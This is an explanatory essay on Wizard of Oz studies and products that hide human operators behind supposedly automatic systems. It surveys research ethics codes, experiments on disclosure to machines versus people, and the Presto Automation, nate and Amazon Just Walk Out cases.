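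Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016) considered the same question under the previous version of the code in *Bots as Virtual Confederates*. They thought a conservative reading would forbid deception in research, but noted that the guidance on honesty was mostly aimed at engineers who build products. The phrase "appropriate parties" in the current version allows a looser reading, in which a researcher satisfies the principle by disclosing the deception to participants after the session and to readers in the paper.

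ACM's conduct fits the looser reading. It has published Wizard of Oz studies, including Khadpe's, since adopting the 2018 code. Its separate policy for authors, the Publications Policy on Research Involving Human Participants and Subjects (2021), opens with concerns about consent, risk and coercion, and the legal duty in many countries to obtain review beforehand. The literal reading matches the principle's wording, but almost nobody in the field follows it.

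### Seven safeguards

Combined, the codes and the customs around them give seven safeguards for a study with a hidden operator.

1. Agreement to take part. Participants know that they are in a study and can refuse. The APA code and the Common Rule both require this, with exceptions. A warning that the researchers may mislead them is a legal condition only for the Common Rule exemption. Elsewhere it is university policy or custom.
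2. Independent review. People without a conflicting interest examine the plan before the study starts. This comes from the Common Rule. The APA code requires psychologists to obtain approval where an institution demands it.
3. No feasible alternative. The researcher has to show that an honest method would not work. This comes from the APA code. The Common Rule has a similar condition for changing consent, but it concerns whether the study is practicable, not whether deception is necessary.
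4. Limited harm and duration. The APA code rules out deception about research that is likely to cause pain or severe distress, and the Common Rule limits a waiver to studies of minimal risk. Only the Common Rule exemption limits duration.
5. Debriefing. The APA code makes it a duty. The Common Rule requires it after a waiver or alteration only where appropriate, and the exemption does not require it.
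6. Withdrawal of data. Of the three codes, only the APA's gives participants this right once they have learned about the deception. The Common Rule lets people stop taking part at any time, but its consent section contains no right to take back what they have already given. A review board may add one, as the UNC-Chapel Hill's *Research Involving Deception or Withholding of Information* (2025) guidance notes.
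7. Publication that names the operator. The paper makes clear that a person produced the responses, and describes who it was and what that person could do. The ACM principle and the APA's rules against false statements about findings forbid passing off the operator's performance as the machine's. The details about the operator are only custom.

These safeguards bind researchers, and whether they should also bind companies is a separate question. Even in a laboratory, they correct false beliefs better than they protect privacy. Researchers can explain in a debriefing that a person was listening, not a machine. They can also remove a participant's recording from the analysis, and the Linköping researchers offered to destroy dialogues, but the operator has still heard what the participant said. For studies on sensitive subjects, agreement and review beforehand therefore matter more than anything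 the researcher does afterwards.

### What papers report about the operator

In her 2012 review, *Wizard of Oz Studies in HRI* (human-robot interaction), the robotics researcher Laurel Riek looked at whether papers described the operator, and whether the researchers had trained the operator or limited what the operator could do. She also proposed guidelines for reporting such studies.

Readers need to know the operator's training and limits to judge a result. An untrained operator may treat the first participant differently from the twentieth, and an operator with no limits gives the robot a person's understanding. If a paper leaves out the training, readers can't tell whether its operators improvised. Khadpe's 2020 paper gives these details.

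*Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (Rosén, Billing and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier review, by three of the same researchers, that found a trend of under-reporting ethical conduct in the field. The 2021 paper also found no standard practice for handling the ethics of Wizard of Oz studies, nine years after Riek's guidelines. The review covered human-robot interaction research in general, so it does not show whether descriptions of operators have improved. It does suggest that readers often cannot tell from a robotics paper whether the researchers obtained consent or debriefed participants.

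### Whether researchers should deceive at all

Experimental economists generally forbid deception. Krafft and colleagues explain that the rule is mainly meant to keep later experiments reliable, and less to protect the people deceived. Once people learn that researchers lie, they will expect tricks in honest experiments too and change their behaviour. An economist who promises participants real money for their choices needs them to believe the promise.

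In practice economists are less strict about omission. Surveys of economists and of participants found explicit deception less acceptable than deception by omission, and several influential field experiments have relied on omission. Wizard of Oz studies have used both. Kelley told people he would be next door but not what he would be doing there. Zoltan and her colleagues had participants "train" a speech recogniser that did not exist, and the researchers in the 2026 moral-dilemma study told participants that an autonomous AI was judging. A rule against lying would prohibit the last two studies but might permit Kelley's.

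Psychologists also disagree about their own code. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong summarises Baumrind's 1985 argument that deception prevents truly informed consent, fails to respect people's dignity, may upset them, makes them distrustful and less honest in later studies, and damages the reputation of researchers. The objection about distrust is the same as the economists', but the objections about consent and dignity would hold even if no participant ever found out.

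Computing researchers have no settled view on consent and deception. Krafft and colleagues cite a survey of researchers who study online collaboration, in which 22 percent said informed consent is always necessary. Communications researchers tended to be more comfortable with deception than information scientists and computer scientists.

Rosén and colleagues argue that participants who don't understand a robot's actual capabilities carry false expectations into later encounters, and lose trust when real robots fall short. Most people have little other experience with robots to correct the impression they get in a laboratory. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a short discussion paper that has no data on how long such beliefs last or how many participants still hold them after a debriefing.

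Debriefing corrects a participant's belief about the robot, but it also teaches the participant that researchers deceive people. Economists worry about that lesson, which matters most when the same students take part in one experiment after another. Roboticists worry about leaving false beliefs about the robot uncorrected, most of all when participants have never met a robot before and may soon buy or work with one. For most Wizard of Oz studies, the case for a full debriefing seems much stronger than the case against it. The debriefing should cover what the robot can do unaided, since participants who learn only that a person controlled it still do not know how much it could have done alone.

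*Debriefing and accountability in deceptive research*, a 2008 paper in an ethics journal, treats deception as a wrong that needs justification. It holds that researchers who debrief participants owe them an apology as well as an explanation. On this view, debriefing does not undo the deception. If a researcher would be embarrassed to apologize, that is some evidence that the study did not justify the deception.

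The other reply is to warn participants beforehand, in general terms, that the researchers will withhold something. This meets the objection about consent, at least in part. Krafft and colleagues observe that a strict principle of respect for persons rules out most deception unless the participant has agreed to it. But people who know that something is hidden have a reason to look for the slips that gave Khadpe's operators away.

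Telling participants that a person is operating the machine removes the deception, and Kelley's definition of the method includes such sessions. Disclosure would have ruined the Linköping studies, which depended on people unconsciously speaking as they would to a computer. It would do much less damage to a study of which functions people want from a calendar, or of whether they can follow a robot's gestures. A researcher therefore has to explain why the participants' false belief matters to the particular question. The APA's rules already require this, since they allow deception only when no honest method is feasible.

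That condition has become harder to meet now that language models can hold a conversation. A researcher who hides a person or a script to control exactly what the "AI" says has to justify not using a real language model, which would avoid that deception.

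## Experiments on what people do when they think a machine, or a person, is there

Dahlbäck and colleagues justified hiding the operator by arguing that people talk differently to machines. Eberhart, Bansal and McMillan (2021), in *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues*, gave the same reason for telling 30 programmers that the human experts answering their questions were an "advanced AI". If people do behave differently, hiding the operator also matters in products, because customers who believe no person is there will say or do things they would otherwise avoid. Otherwise, researchers have less reason to deceive participants, and the concealment harms customers less.

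To test how believing a machine or a person is there affects what people do, an experimenter has to vary that belief separately from who is actually operating the system. Comparing a machine with a person isn't enough, because the two also differ in how well they do the job.

### A virtual interviewer with two cover stories

*It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, describes such an experiment on health-screening interviews. The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist, a classified-advertising website. Each participant talked to an animated interviewer on a screen, who began with small talk, moved on to symptoms such as trouble sleeping, and finished with cheerful questions, such as what the person was most proud of.

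The researchers randomly assigned participants to hear one of two cover stories. Some heard that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer, and others that she was like a puppet, with a colleague in another room who could see and hear them and would choose her lines from a prerecorded set. Under either story, the interviewer could actually be automatic or controlled by a hidden operator who decided when she spoke, nodded or asked a follow-up question.

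The operators were not supposed to know which story a participant had heard, and the researchers dropped 21 sessions in which an operator found out. They also dropped sessions in which the software failed, and participants whose answer afterwards about who had controlled the interviewer did not match the story they had heard. That left 154 people, 77 for each story. Fifty-seven had talked to a human-operated interviewer and 97 to an automatic one.

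| Average score | Told "computer" | Told "person" | Really a person | Really automatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of being judged | 16.5 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| Trying to look good | 56.3 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 58.4 |
| Usability of the system | 72.5 | 68.5 | 73.9 | 67.2 |

People who believed a computer was interviewing them reported less fear of being judged. They also made less effort to look good, which the researchers measured by asking how far people agreed with flattering statements such as "I never regret my decisions". Whether a person or software actually operated the interviewer made no detectable difference to either score. People rated the human-operated version as more usable whatever they had been told about the operator, probably because the software made more mistakes.

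A listener made people guarded only if they knew the listener was there. One participant who had heard about the colleague complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." A company that put hidden workers behind a supposedly automatic counsellor could expect the same openness from customers who would have held back had they known.

The effect is modest, however. The paper reports a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. The difference in how much people tried to look good was barely statistically significant. The analysis leaves out more than a third of the people recruited. Some were dropped because they did not accept the cover story, which leaves the people most likely to respond to it.

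The conference paper also measured how people felt about disclosing things, not what they disclosed. According to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, the journal article on the experiment reports that people disclosed information more openly when they thought they were speaking only to a computer. USC, the researchers' university, announced that people had been more honest about their symptoms. Honesty is harder to establish than openness because the researchers would need to know what symptoms each person really had.

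Each participant had a single conversation and filled in the questionnaires right after it. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Vardoulakis suggesting that the benefit may fade, since patients who dealt with a virtual human repeatedly became more concerned with making a good impression. Participants given the "person" story were also told that a colleague would watch the entire interview. Customers who learned that a worker reviewed one recording in a thousand might react much less strongly.

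### When the partner is a language model

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, also varied what participants believed about their partner separately from what the partner was, using text and a language model. Each participant spent about 15 minutes online taking turns with an unseen partner to answer increasingly personal questions, a procedure psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. The researchers had collected the partner's answers in advance, some from students in a laboratory and some from PaLM 2, a Google model told to play six students. They told participants that the partner was either a human or an AI.

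The comparison covered 334 German university students. One of the four groups read answers written by people but believed an AI was producing them, which is roughly the situation of a customer whose "AI" is a hidden worker.

Participants who believed their partner was human felt closer to that partner if they read the model's answers rather than real students' answers, apparently because the model's answers contained more personal disclosure. When the partner was labeled an AI, participants felt less close, though some closeness still developed, and they wrote shorter replies. This seems to contradict the interview experiment, where people were more forthcoming with what they believed was a machine.

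A plausible explanation is that people wanted different things from the two conversations. Someone describing symptoms to a stranger risks being judged and gains little from the stranger's interest, so talking to a machine is a relief. Someone trying to make a friend wants that interest, and a machine can't supply it. If this is right, hiding an operator would make people more open in a medical or financial service but less engaged in a companionship service, where the company would be hiding something customers would have valued.

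Kleinert and colleagues' experiment was limited to participants aged 18 to 35, and its prewritten answers could not respond to anything the participants wrote. The data date from spring 2024, when language models were weaker and people had less experience with them.

Other recent work is relevant to the explanation but can't confirm it, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people's beliefs. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) reports that people disclosed more deeply to generative AI when they both saw it as non-human and felt that it followed their way of thinking. In the group the paper uses to illustrate this, the odds of deep disclosure were about 11 times higher. But the paper notes that people who already tended to disclose a lot may have rated the AI more generously in hindsight.

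*Look into my eyes*, a study of eyewitness interviews, has the same problem. An avatar questioned 53 of the witnesses, and the study compares the 39 who thought a hidden human had controlled it with the 14 who thought a computer had. The two groups recalled similar amounts of correct information, but the group that thought a computer was in control was more accurate in free recall, at about 94 percent against just under 90. The belief may have caused this difference, or more careful witnesses may have been more likely to guess "computer".

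People's choice of topic may change less than how freely they talk. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) combines three laboratory experiments in which 26, 27 and 61 participants answered personal questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker. Hidden operators ran both machines from a script. The participants made 606 disclosures, on subjects from student finances to mental health. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reports that controlled comparisons of this kind found no significant difference in the topics people chose. However, the questions had already set the subject, which left little room for a difference.

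People also volunteer personal information to machines that don't need it. In *Personally speaking* (Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal, 2026), a hidden operator ran a spoken daily planner that gave at most minimal social responses. Users still often told it things about themselves, and they continued to do so over several sessions. An operator behind a scheduling or shopping assistant will therefore probably hear more than the task requires, even if the company did not intend to collect the extra information.

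### A mouse with nothing added

Beliefs about a machine might also change how well people think it works, or even how well they perform with it. In medicine, a placebo effect is an improvement that comes from the patient's expectations rather than the treatment. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) looked for a similar effect from AI washing, which means overstating AI's role in a product or service.

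In one experiment, 28 students used the same ordinary office mouse under three descriptions. One was plain. In another, machine learning supposedly smoothed out jerky movements and sped up long ones. In the third, software supposedly adjusted the cursor to the user's heart rate, blood oxygen and sweat. To make the deception convincing, the researchers staged a connection error, had students rest their left hand on a sensor that measured nothing, and asked them to take off their wristwatches to avoid "measurement errors".

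Before each round, students predicted how well they would do with that version of the mouse compared with the others, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The average prediction was 3.6 for the plain mouse and 5.6 for both the "predictive" and "biosensor" mice. The students then clicked on targets of various sizes and distances, for a total of 675 clicks each.

The researchers scored the clicking with Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing. It rates the difficulty of a target in bits, as

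difficulty = log₂(2 × distance ÷ width),

so a target 2 cm wide and 16 cm away has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits. The time people need to hit a target rises in a straight line with its difficulty. Dividing difficulty by time gives throughput, a single score for speed and accuracy together.

Throughput was 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse, 5.57 with the "predictive" one and 5.60 with the "biosensor" one. Students missed 9.0, 8.2 and 9.0 percent of targets, respectively. By the fitted lines, hitting that 4-bit target would take about 0.78 seconds with the plain mouse and 0.77 with the "predictive" one. None of these differences was statistically significant.

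The students did not rate their workload differently afterwards either. Their usability scores were 83 out of 100 for both the plain and "predictive" versions and 73 for the "biosensor" version, but that drop was statistically significant in only one of two tests. In interviews, students described the "predictive" mouse as smoother and faster, and none suspected a trick, even when the researchers asked about deception.

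The experiment had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. Nearly all of the students were in technical subjects, and people have so much practice with a mouse that a label may have little effect on how they use it. Earlier placebo experiments had conflicting results. Von Felten and colleagues cite one in which a sham AI made people faster, and another in which people rated their own performance higher both before and after the task, though it hadn't improved.

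The comparison with hidden operators is limited, because a hidden operator improves the product. The mouse's false label raised expectations without making the mouse work any better. A restaurant chain that buys an "AI" order taker with typists behind it has the same inflated expectations, but the typists meet them. The chain can't detect the typists by checking whether the orders are right, and its staff may well rate the system highly, as people rated the human-operated interviewer. It would have to ask what share of orders the system completes without human help.

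### Judging a company that overstates or denies its use of AI

*AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) tested how people react when they find out that a company's claim about using AI was false. The study asked 401 people in the United States to imagine shopping for health insurance. The fictitious insurer claimed either to use AI or not to use it. Months later in the story, the person fell ill, the insurance paid less than expected, and the person learned whether the company had really used AI to calculate the coverage. About 100 people read each version, and participants rated the company from 1 to 7.

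| Claim and truth | Attitude to the company | Likelihood of renewing | Sense of betrayal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claimed AI, used AI | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Claimed AI, used none | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Denied AI, used AI | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| Denied AI, used none | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared honest and dishonest companies that made the same claim about using AI. When companies claimed to use AI, it made almost no difference whether the claim was true. When they denied using it, the dishonest company scored far worse on attitude than the honest one, by 1.27 points. The researchers concluded that people judge a company harshly for falsely denying that it uses AI but don't much mind if it falsely claims to, perhaps because they have come to expect exaggeration about AI.

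The same table supports a quite different conclusion if one compares companies that did the same thing. On this comparison, falsely claiming to use AI hurts a company more than falsely denying it. Neither the second company nor the fourth used AI, and the one that claimed to scored 0.95 points lower on attitude and 0.84 lower on renewal. The first and third both used AI, and the one that denied it scored only 0.37 lower on attitude and 0.09 lower on renewal. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla did not test these differences, but with 100 people in each group the 0.95-point gap is about five times its standard error.

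A simpler explanation that fits all four rows is that people didn't want AI involved in their health insurance, so any sign of it, in what the company said or did, lowered their opinion of the company. That would also explain why companies that truthfully claimed to use AI scored no better than those that falsely claimed to. The results may differ for products that people want to be automatic, because health insurance is an unusually hostile setting and everyone in the experiment had just imagined receiving less money than expected.

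The experiment also leaves out the hidden operator. People who read about the false boast learned only that the company "did not use artificial intelligence to calculate your coverage", not that a worker had been reading their medical records while the company told them software was doing it. The finding that people judge overstatement mildly therefore applies, at best, to exaggerated advertising.

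### An unseen person in the home

Home robots raise the privacy question most directly, because whoever controls one may be looking around a bedroom. In *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator*, Yamamoto, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025) had 36 people, 33 of them engineering students, ask a Toyota robot to fetch a pen. The paper appeared in December 2025 but refers to a competition planned for October 2020 as upcoming, so the experiment is several years older.

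Each participant used the robot under three descriptions of how it was controlled, communicating by text chat. When the robot was supposedly remote-controlled, the participant chatted with a human helper. When it was supposedly autonomous, the participant chatted with the robot. In the mixed version, the robot joined a three-way chat and openly asked the helper for assistance picking up the pen.

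The robot did nearly the same thing each time. It always drove itself across the room, even when the helper pretended to steer. The helper always marked the pen on the camera image, but did so secretly in the "autonomous" version.

Participants rated the supposedly autonomous robot friendliest, at an average of 4.0 on a five-point scale from unfriendly to friendly. The mixed version averaged 3.8 and the remote-controlled version 3.2. The helper's presence in the chat may explain much of this difference, since the remote-controlled robot never spoke and participants had little reason to call it friendly.

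When participants ranked the three versions at the end, however, they put the autonomous one last for sense of security, with an average rank of 2.5 against about 1.8 for each version with a known human helper. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that people wanted someone to keep watch over an immature technology. Their evidence is inconsistent, because just after each session participants had rated the autonomous robot as slightly more relaxing than the remote-controlled one. If the ranking is right, a person who secretly helps a robot provides supervision that users would find reassuring if they knew about it.

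Participants in that experiment fetched a pen in a laboratory, where a remote operator could see nothing private. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked about real household tasks in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, but their 21 participants, all aged 18 to 34, only read descriptions and watched a video. The survey described four versions of the same robot: one fully autonomous, one that learned from its owner's demonstrations, one driven remotely by a professional operator, and one driven by its owner.

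Participants rated their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results, on a five-point scale. Yang and colleagues then fitted a model to the ratings:

agency = 3.37 − 0.87A − 2.00T + 0.98(A × T) + 1.25R

Here A is 1 if the robot acts on its own, T is 1 if a third party programs or drives it, and R is 1 if the user trusts that third party. A robot scores about 3.4 if its owner drives it, 2.5 if its owner teaches it, and 1.4 if it has a professional operator. A fully autonomous robot scores 1.5, because the manufacturer that programmed it counts as a third party.

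Participants therefore felt about equally little control over a robot that a stranger drove and one that its manufacturer had programmed. By this measure, an owner who believed the robot was autonomous would feel almost no loss of control on learning about the operator. A difference did appear in the comments about privacy. Over a third of participants raised security or trust concerns about low-risk chores such as fetching the mail and watering plants while the owner was away. One did not want a stranger to see packages and perhaps a home address.

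Their objections depended on the task and on trust. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, some participants preferred a human operator to a robot acting on its own, and one compared the operator to a pet sitter. Trust raises the predicted agency score for the professional operator from 1.4 to 2.6, about the same as for a robot the owner has taught. When a mistake could harm someone's health, as in making a snack for a child with allergies, most wanted to drive the robot themselves and ranked full autonomy last.

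"Over a third" of 21 people is about eight, and people often object in surveys to things they tolerate once they own the product. The pattern is still informative. These participants were deciding whom to let into their homes, which they could do only because the survey told them an operator existed.

### A false boast and a hidden person

A company that sells hidden labour as AI exaggerates what its software can do and conceals a person. The insurance experiment tested only the exaggeration, and the researchers interpreted the results as showing that people hardly minded it. The interview experiment and the robot survey dealt with the presence of a person, which people did mind. They spoke more guardedly when they knew someone was listening, and some did not want a stranger handling their mail.

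This suggests that how much concealment matters to users depends mainly on what the operator can see or hear. A burger order reveals little, so a drive-through customer has probably lost little by not knowing about the typist. A symptom checker or a robot in the kitchen can reveal much more. Investors and buyers are hurt instead by exaggerated claims about the software they paid for. None of these experiments studied them, since all the participants were students or other members of the public with no money at stake in those claims.

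No one seems to have run an experiment in which real customers learn, after months of use, that a person had been helping to run their product. The closest research is on the opposite deception, an AI posing as a person. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, researchers told participants at the end that one of their chat partners had been an AI. They then asked how convinced participants had been that it was human, and what they had liked most and least about the conversations. The answers show a first reaction to a stranger's deception, but they can't show whether someone would cancel a subscription, ask for recordings back, or keep using the product and say less to it.

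The experiments also haven't varied the operator's role or how often the operator steps in. People might object to a worker who does everything but accept one who approves a draft or answers an occasional question. No one has compared an employee bound by strict privacy rules with an anonymous contractor abroad, although Yang and colleagues' results suggest that trust in the operator would matter a great deal.

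University researchers would find it hard to run the missing experiment from scratch, because they would have to deceive people for months, far longer than the single day the Common Rule exemption allows. A company that already has hidden operators could run it while correcting the deception. It could tell a random half of its customers now what the operators do and how often, tell the other half a month later, and compare cancellations and product use between the two groups during that month. The second half would stay deceived for an extra month, which would be hard to defend if the company could have told everyone at once.

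## Products sold as automatic and run by people

Researchers who hide an operator usually do so for an hour or two per participant. Some companies have done it for years with paying customers, though the quality of the evidence varies widely. The SEC has made formal findings about Presto Automation. Prosecutors have charged the founder of the shopping app nate, who denies the charges. Other well-known accounts come from anonymous sources whom the companies contradict, or from workers who could see only their own part of the process.

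### How start-ups took up the method

Kelley hid behind a curtain to learn how people would phrase their requests, and founders borrowed the idea to learn whether anyone wanted their product. A start-up that spends a year writing software nobody wants may not survive, and having a few people answer requests by hand for a month costs much less. Eric Ries's *The Lean Startup* (2011), a widely read management book, calls this "Wizard of Oz testing". His example is Aardvark, whose service passed a user's question to an acquaintance who might know the answer. Aardvark's staff did much of the matching by hand, out of sight, while the company worked out whether people would use it.

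Ries also describes a "concierge" test, in which staff serve a few customers by hand and the customers know it. This is more honest than hiding the staff, but it can mislead the company, because some customers may be paying for a person's attention and would leave if software took over. Hiding the staff avoids this problem. Dahlbäck and colleagues hid theirs for the same reason, because people behave differently when they know they are dealing with a person.

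A company can use a hidden operator to test whether people will pay for a service at a certain price and speed, but the test doesn't show whether anyone can write the software or what it would cost to run. Suppose 1,000 people each pay a dollar for an errand that takes a worker ten minutes, and the worker earns six dollars an hour. The company pays the worker a dollar per errand, so it earns nothing. An investor who hears only about the 1,000 customers could easily miss that the business depends on software the company hasn't tested.

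A test has probably become a product when someone outside the company makes a decision that depends on the machine working by itself. This is a better sign than the public launch, because companies often launch unfinished things and even a limited trial can mislead the people in it. While the only such decision is the founder's own, about whether to write the software, the operator is part of a test. Once a restaurant chain signs a contract to save on wages, or a fund buys shares because the software will scale, the operator is part of a product, and somebody is relying on the company's claim that the machine works by itself.

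How long people do the work is a rougher guide to whether a company is running a test, since a test can stop once it has answered its question. The founders of Julie Desk answered customers by hand for eight months and then changed the arrangement. When a company hires and trains shift workers with no date for replacing them, it's hard to say what it is still testing.

Companies have differed in when they disclosed the human work. Expensify, which makes expense-claim software, acknowledged in 2017 that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had transcribed some of the receipts that customers thought its "SmartScan" technology was reading. Facebook's assistant M, available to a limited group of users from 2015 to 2018, also relied heavily on contractors, but Facebook had announced at the start that people trained and supervised it.

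### Presto Automation and its percentages

Presto's is the best-documented case. The SEC order of January 2025 quotes internal messages and gives dates and percentages. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no judge weighed the company's side. But the most important percentages also appear in Presto's own stock-market filings from late 2023, made after it had learned of the investigation.

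Presto used the name Presto Voice for three different systems. From at least November 2021, the only units in commercial use ran on technology owned by a supplier, Hi Auto, at restaurants of Presto's largest customer. Presto's executives understood that Hi Auto used human agents to some extent, but the company did not know in detail how much.

In September 2022, Presto began installing its own software at other customers' restaurants. This version could not process any order unless an agent abroad typed it in from a transcript.

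In June 2023, Presto began piloting a more advanced version at selected restaurants. It worked in much the same way, except that software could handle some orders without an agent. Agents still entered about 70 percent of orders in the pilot. The older version stayed in use at most of the other restaurants until at least December 2023.

Presto's unassisted completion rates come out very differently from the rates it advertised:

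| System | Period | Rate Presto published | Unassisted completion rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hi Auto's technology | From November 2021 | 95% to 99% "automated order completion" | Unknown |
| Presto's original version | September 2022 to at least December 2023 | Above 95% "non-intervention" (January 2023) | 0% |
| Presto's pilot version | June to at least December 2023 | No separate rate | At most about 30% |

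The zero is exact because agents entered every order. The 30 percent is an upper limit, because restaurant staff may have stepped in on some of the roughly 30 orders in 100 that agents left alone. In December 2023 Presto reported that, across all restaurants using its own technology, an average of 85 percent of orders went through without staff intervention. If the pilot restaurants matched that average, staff stepped in on about 15 orders in 100. The unassisted rate would be about 15 percent if those were all orders that no agent touched, and 30 percent if they were all orders that agents were already entering. The true figure for the pilot probably lies between the two.

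Any figure for the supplier's system would be a guess. Hi Auto, the supplier, provided the 95 to 99 percent figures, and Presto passed them on to investors without checking them independently. The SEC's main complaint about these figures was that Presto did not tell investors whose technology had produced them.

In a November 2023 filing meant to correct investors' impression of Presto Voice, Presto said that over 70 percent of the product's orders needed a human agent. Four weeks later, it explained that this figure covered only the few pilot restaurants, and that agents handled every order at the large majority of restaurants, which ran the original version. Presto had understated the human work in the first filing, which helps explain why people who retell the case often apply the 70 percent figure to the whole product.

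Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed in five registration statements (documents a company must file before it offers securities to the public) that its product eliminated human order taking. The pilot of its own technology began in June 2023, so not even a partly automatic version existed when Presto made the claim.

Presto's "non-intervention" rate was useful to restaurant managers, although it did not count intervention by Presto's own agents. The published filings did not explain this omission and used "automated order completion" and "non-intervention" interchangeably. According to later figures, the rate was not reliably above 95 percent even by Presto's own definition, since it averaged 85 percent and reached 95 percent only at certain restaurants.

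In October 2022 a senior Presto executive told colleagues not to quote an automation rate to customers, because the phrase implied that nobody was supervising the system. The executives then debated which term to use instead. In January 2023 another executive objected that Presto was telling investors about accuracy above 95 percent "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". The software was transcribing speech, but people were taking the orders. Several other senior executives raised similar concerns internally. The company did not correct the public figures until that autumn, when it already knew about the investigation.

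In January 2022, before Presto had installed any of its own software, one executive wrote that accuracy was not a major worry with humans in the loop and could reach 95 percent or more. According to a message the next day, Presto would switch to its own system only once it had perfected the human part. The exchange suggests that Presto planned to rely on the agents to make the product accurate enough to sell.

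While these statements were circulating, Presto raised about $49.8 million in an offering tied to its stock-market debut in September 2022 and about $9.5 million in a private sale in May 2023. The SEC ordered Presto to commit no further violations but did not fine the company, after considering its finances, corrections and cooperation. By then Nasdaq had removed Presto's shares from trading.

The order contains almost nothing about the agents themselves and omits their number, pay and hours. The SEC was protecting investors, so it collected the facts that mattered to them.

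### The charges against nate's founder

Albert Saniger founded nate, a shopping app, in 2018. When a shopper tapped "buy" on an item from any retailer's website, the app would supposedly choose the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that contractors, mostly in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York filed parallel criminal charges, and its announcement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, describes hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines. Both accounts are accusations, and they probably rest on much the same evidence because the two cases cover the same conduct.

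Before its public launch in July 2020, nate gave the app to a limited group of users and had people do what the software could not, much as in an ordinary start-up test. But the group included potential investors. An employee of one venture fund bought something through the app and came away believing that the software had made the purchase, although the trial could show only that shoppers liked the service.

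In February 2020, the same employee asked how often the system currently failed and needed a human. Saniger allegedly replied that it succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, and more than 99 percent of the time on the websites that nate's target customers used most. He allegedly added that the figure covered "the automation piece only", left out problems such as declined credit cards, and assumed users who fairly represented the whole world. The SEC alleges that contractors and others were completing virtually all orders manually at that time.

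The complaint treats the reply as false and misleading because it implied that most purchases needed no human. Saniger's lawyers may argue that the conditions attached to the figure mattered. A success rate for "the automation piece" could be accurate for a component tested in isolation without showing how many customers' orders it completed. The share of all orders completed without human help would have left much less room for argument.

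Two funds each invested $4 million in nate in the spring of 2020. In June 2021 nate closed a second round of about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares. In its pitch for that round, nate described neural networks (software that learns from examples) that could read web pages and shop as a person does. According to the complaint, an employee messaged Saniger that same month that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Prosecutors put it at "effectively zero percent".

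Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during product demonstrations so that test purchases would succeed, and gave staff a "VIP" list of potential investors whose orders they should complete promptly. Prosecutors allege that he restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate, told employees to keep the rate secret and called it a trade secret. According to the SEC, most of nate's staff did not know how far the technology had progressed.

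The company also depended on its hidden operators, so a storm where they worked could delay purchases. CBS News, citing the indictment, reports that when a deadly tropical storm hit the Philippines in October 2021, nate set up another call centre in Romania to deal with the backlog. Investors probably did not notice the delay, because staff had been told to process investors' purchases first.

In the autumn of 2021 nate began using bots, simple programs that follow a fixed route through websites they have been trained on. The bots completed a significant portion of orders without a person. Saniger had earlier told investors that bots crashed whenever a shop changed its pages. On the government's account, the claim that nate ran on AI was still false, but the claim that it completed orders without human help had become partly true, because even orders completed by crude bots count as unassisted.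 Neither the complaint nor the prosecutors' announcement gives the share of orders completed without human help after this change, so the "effectively zero" figure cannot be assumed to hold for 2022.

In 2022, the technology news site The Information reported that people were doing the work of the Nate app (Fortune, 2025). The company then failed to raise another funding round and closed in January 2023. Investors lost nearly everything they had put in.

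Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (December 2025), and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. When the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the case in *The First Real Test* (June 2026), pretrial motions were due in September and the criminal court had set a status conference for 5 November. The SEC's civil suit had moved more slowly because the agency first had to serve Saniger in Spain.

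Quinn Emanuel calls it the first case about AI claims to investors to head for trial instead of a settlement. The firm defends companies in such investigations, so it has a reason to present the case as important, but its reasoning is sound. Defendants in earlier cases settled, so nobody had to prove in court what a statement about automation meant to the people who heard it. A trial would let the defence question the witnesses and the data behind the "essentially zero" message.

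### Two disputed stories

In April 2024, The Information reported that Amazon's Just Walk Out shops had needed 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in 2022, far above Amazon's internal target. Amazon replied that the workers mainly labelled video to train the software, and that they checked only a small minority of shopping visits, where the system could not tell with confidence what a customer had taken. It denied that they watched shoppers live to produce the bills.

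The two accounts might describe different work, depending on whether bills waited for the reviews. If they did, the unassisted completion rate would be about 30 percent. If they did not, the reviews would not lower the rate. Amazon's answer suggests that most reviews did not delay a bill but some did. Neither the evidence nor Amazon's denial supports the popular version, in which a thousand people in India secretly acted as remote cashiers, or a claim that Amazon's people only trained the system.

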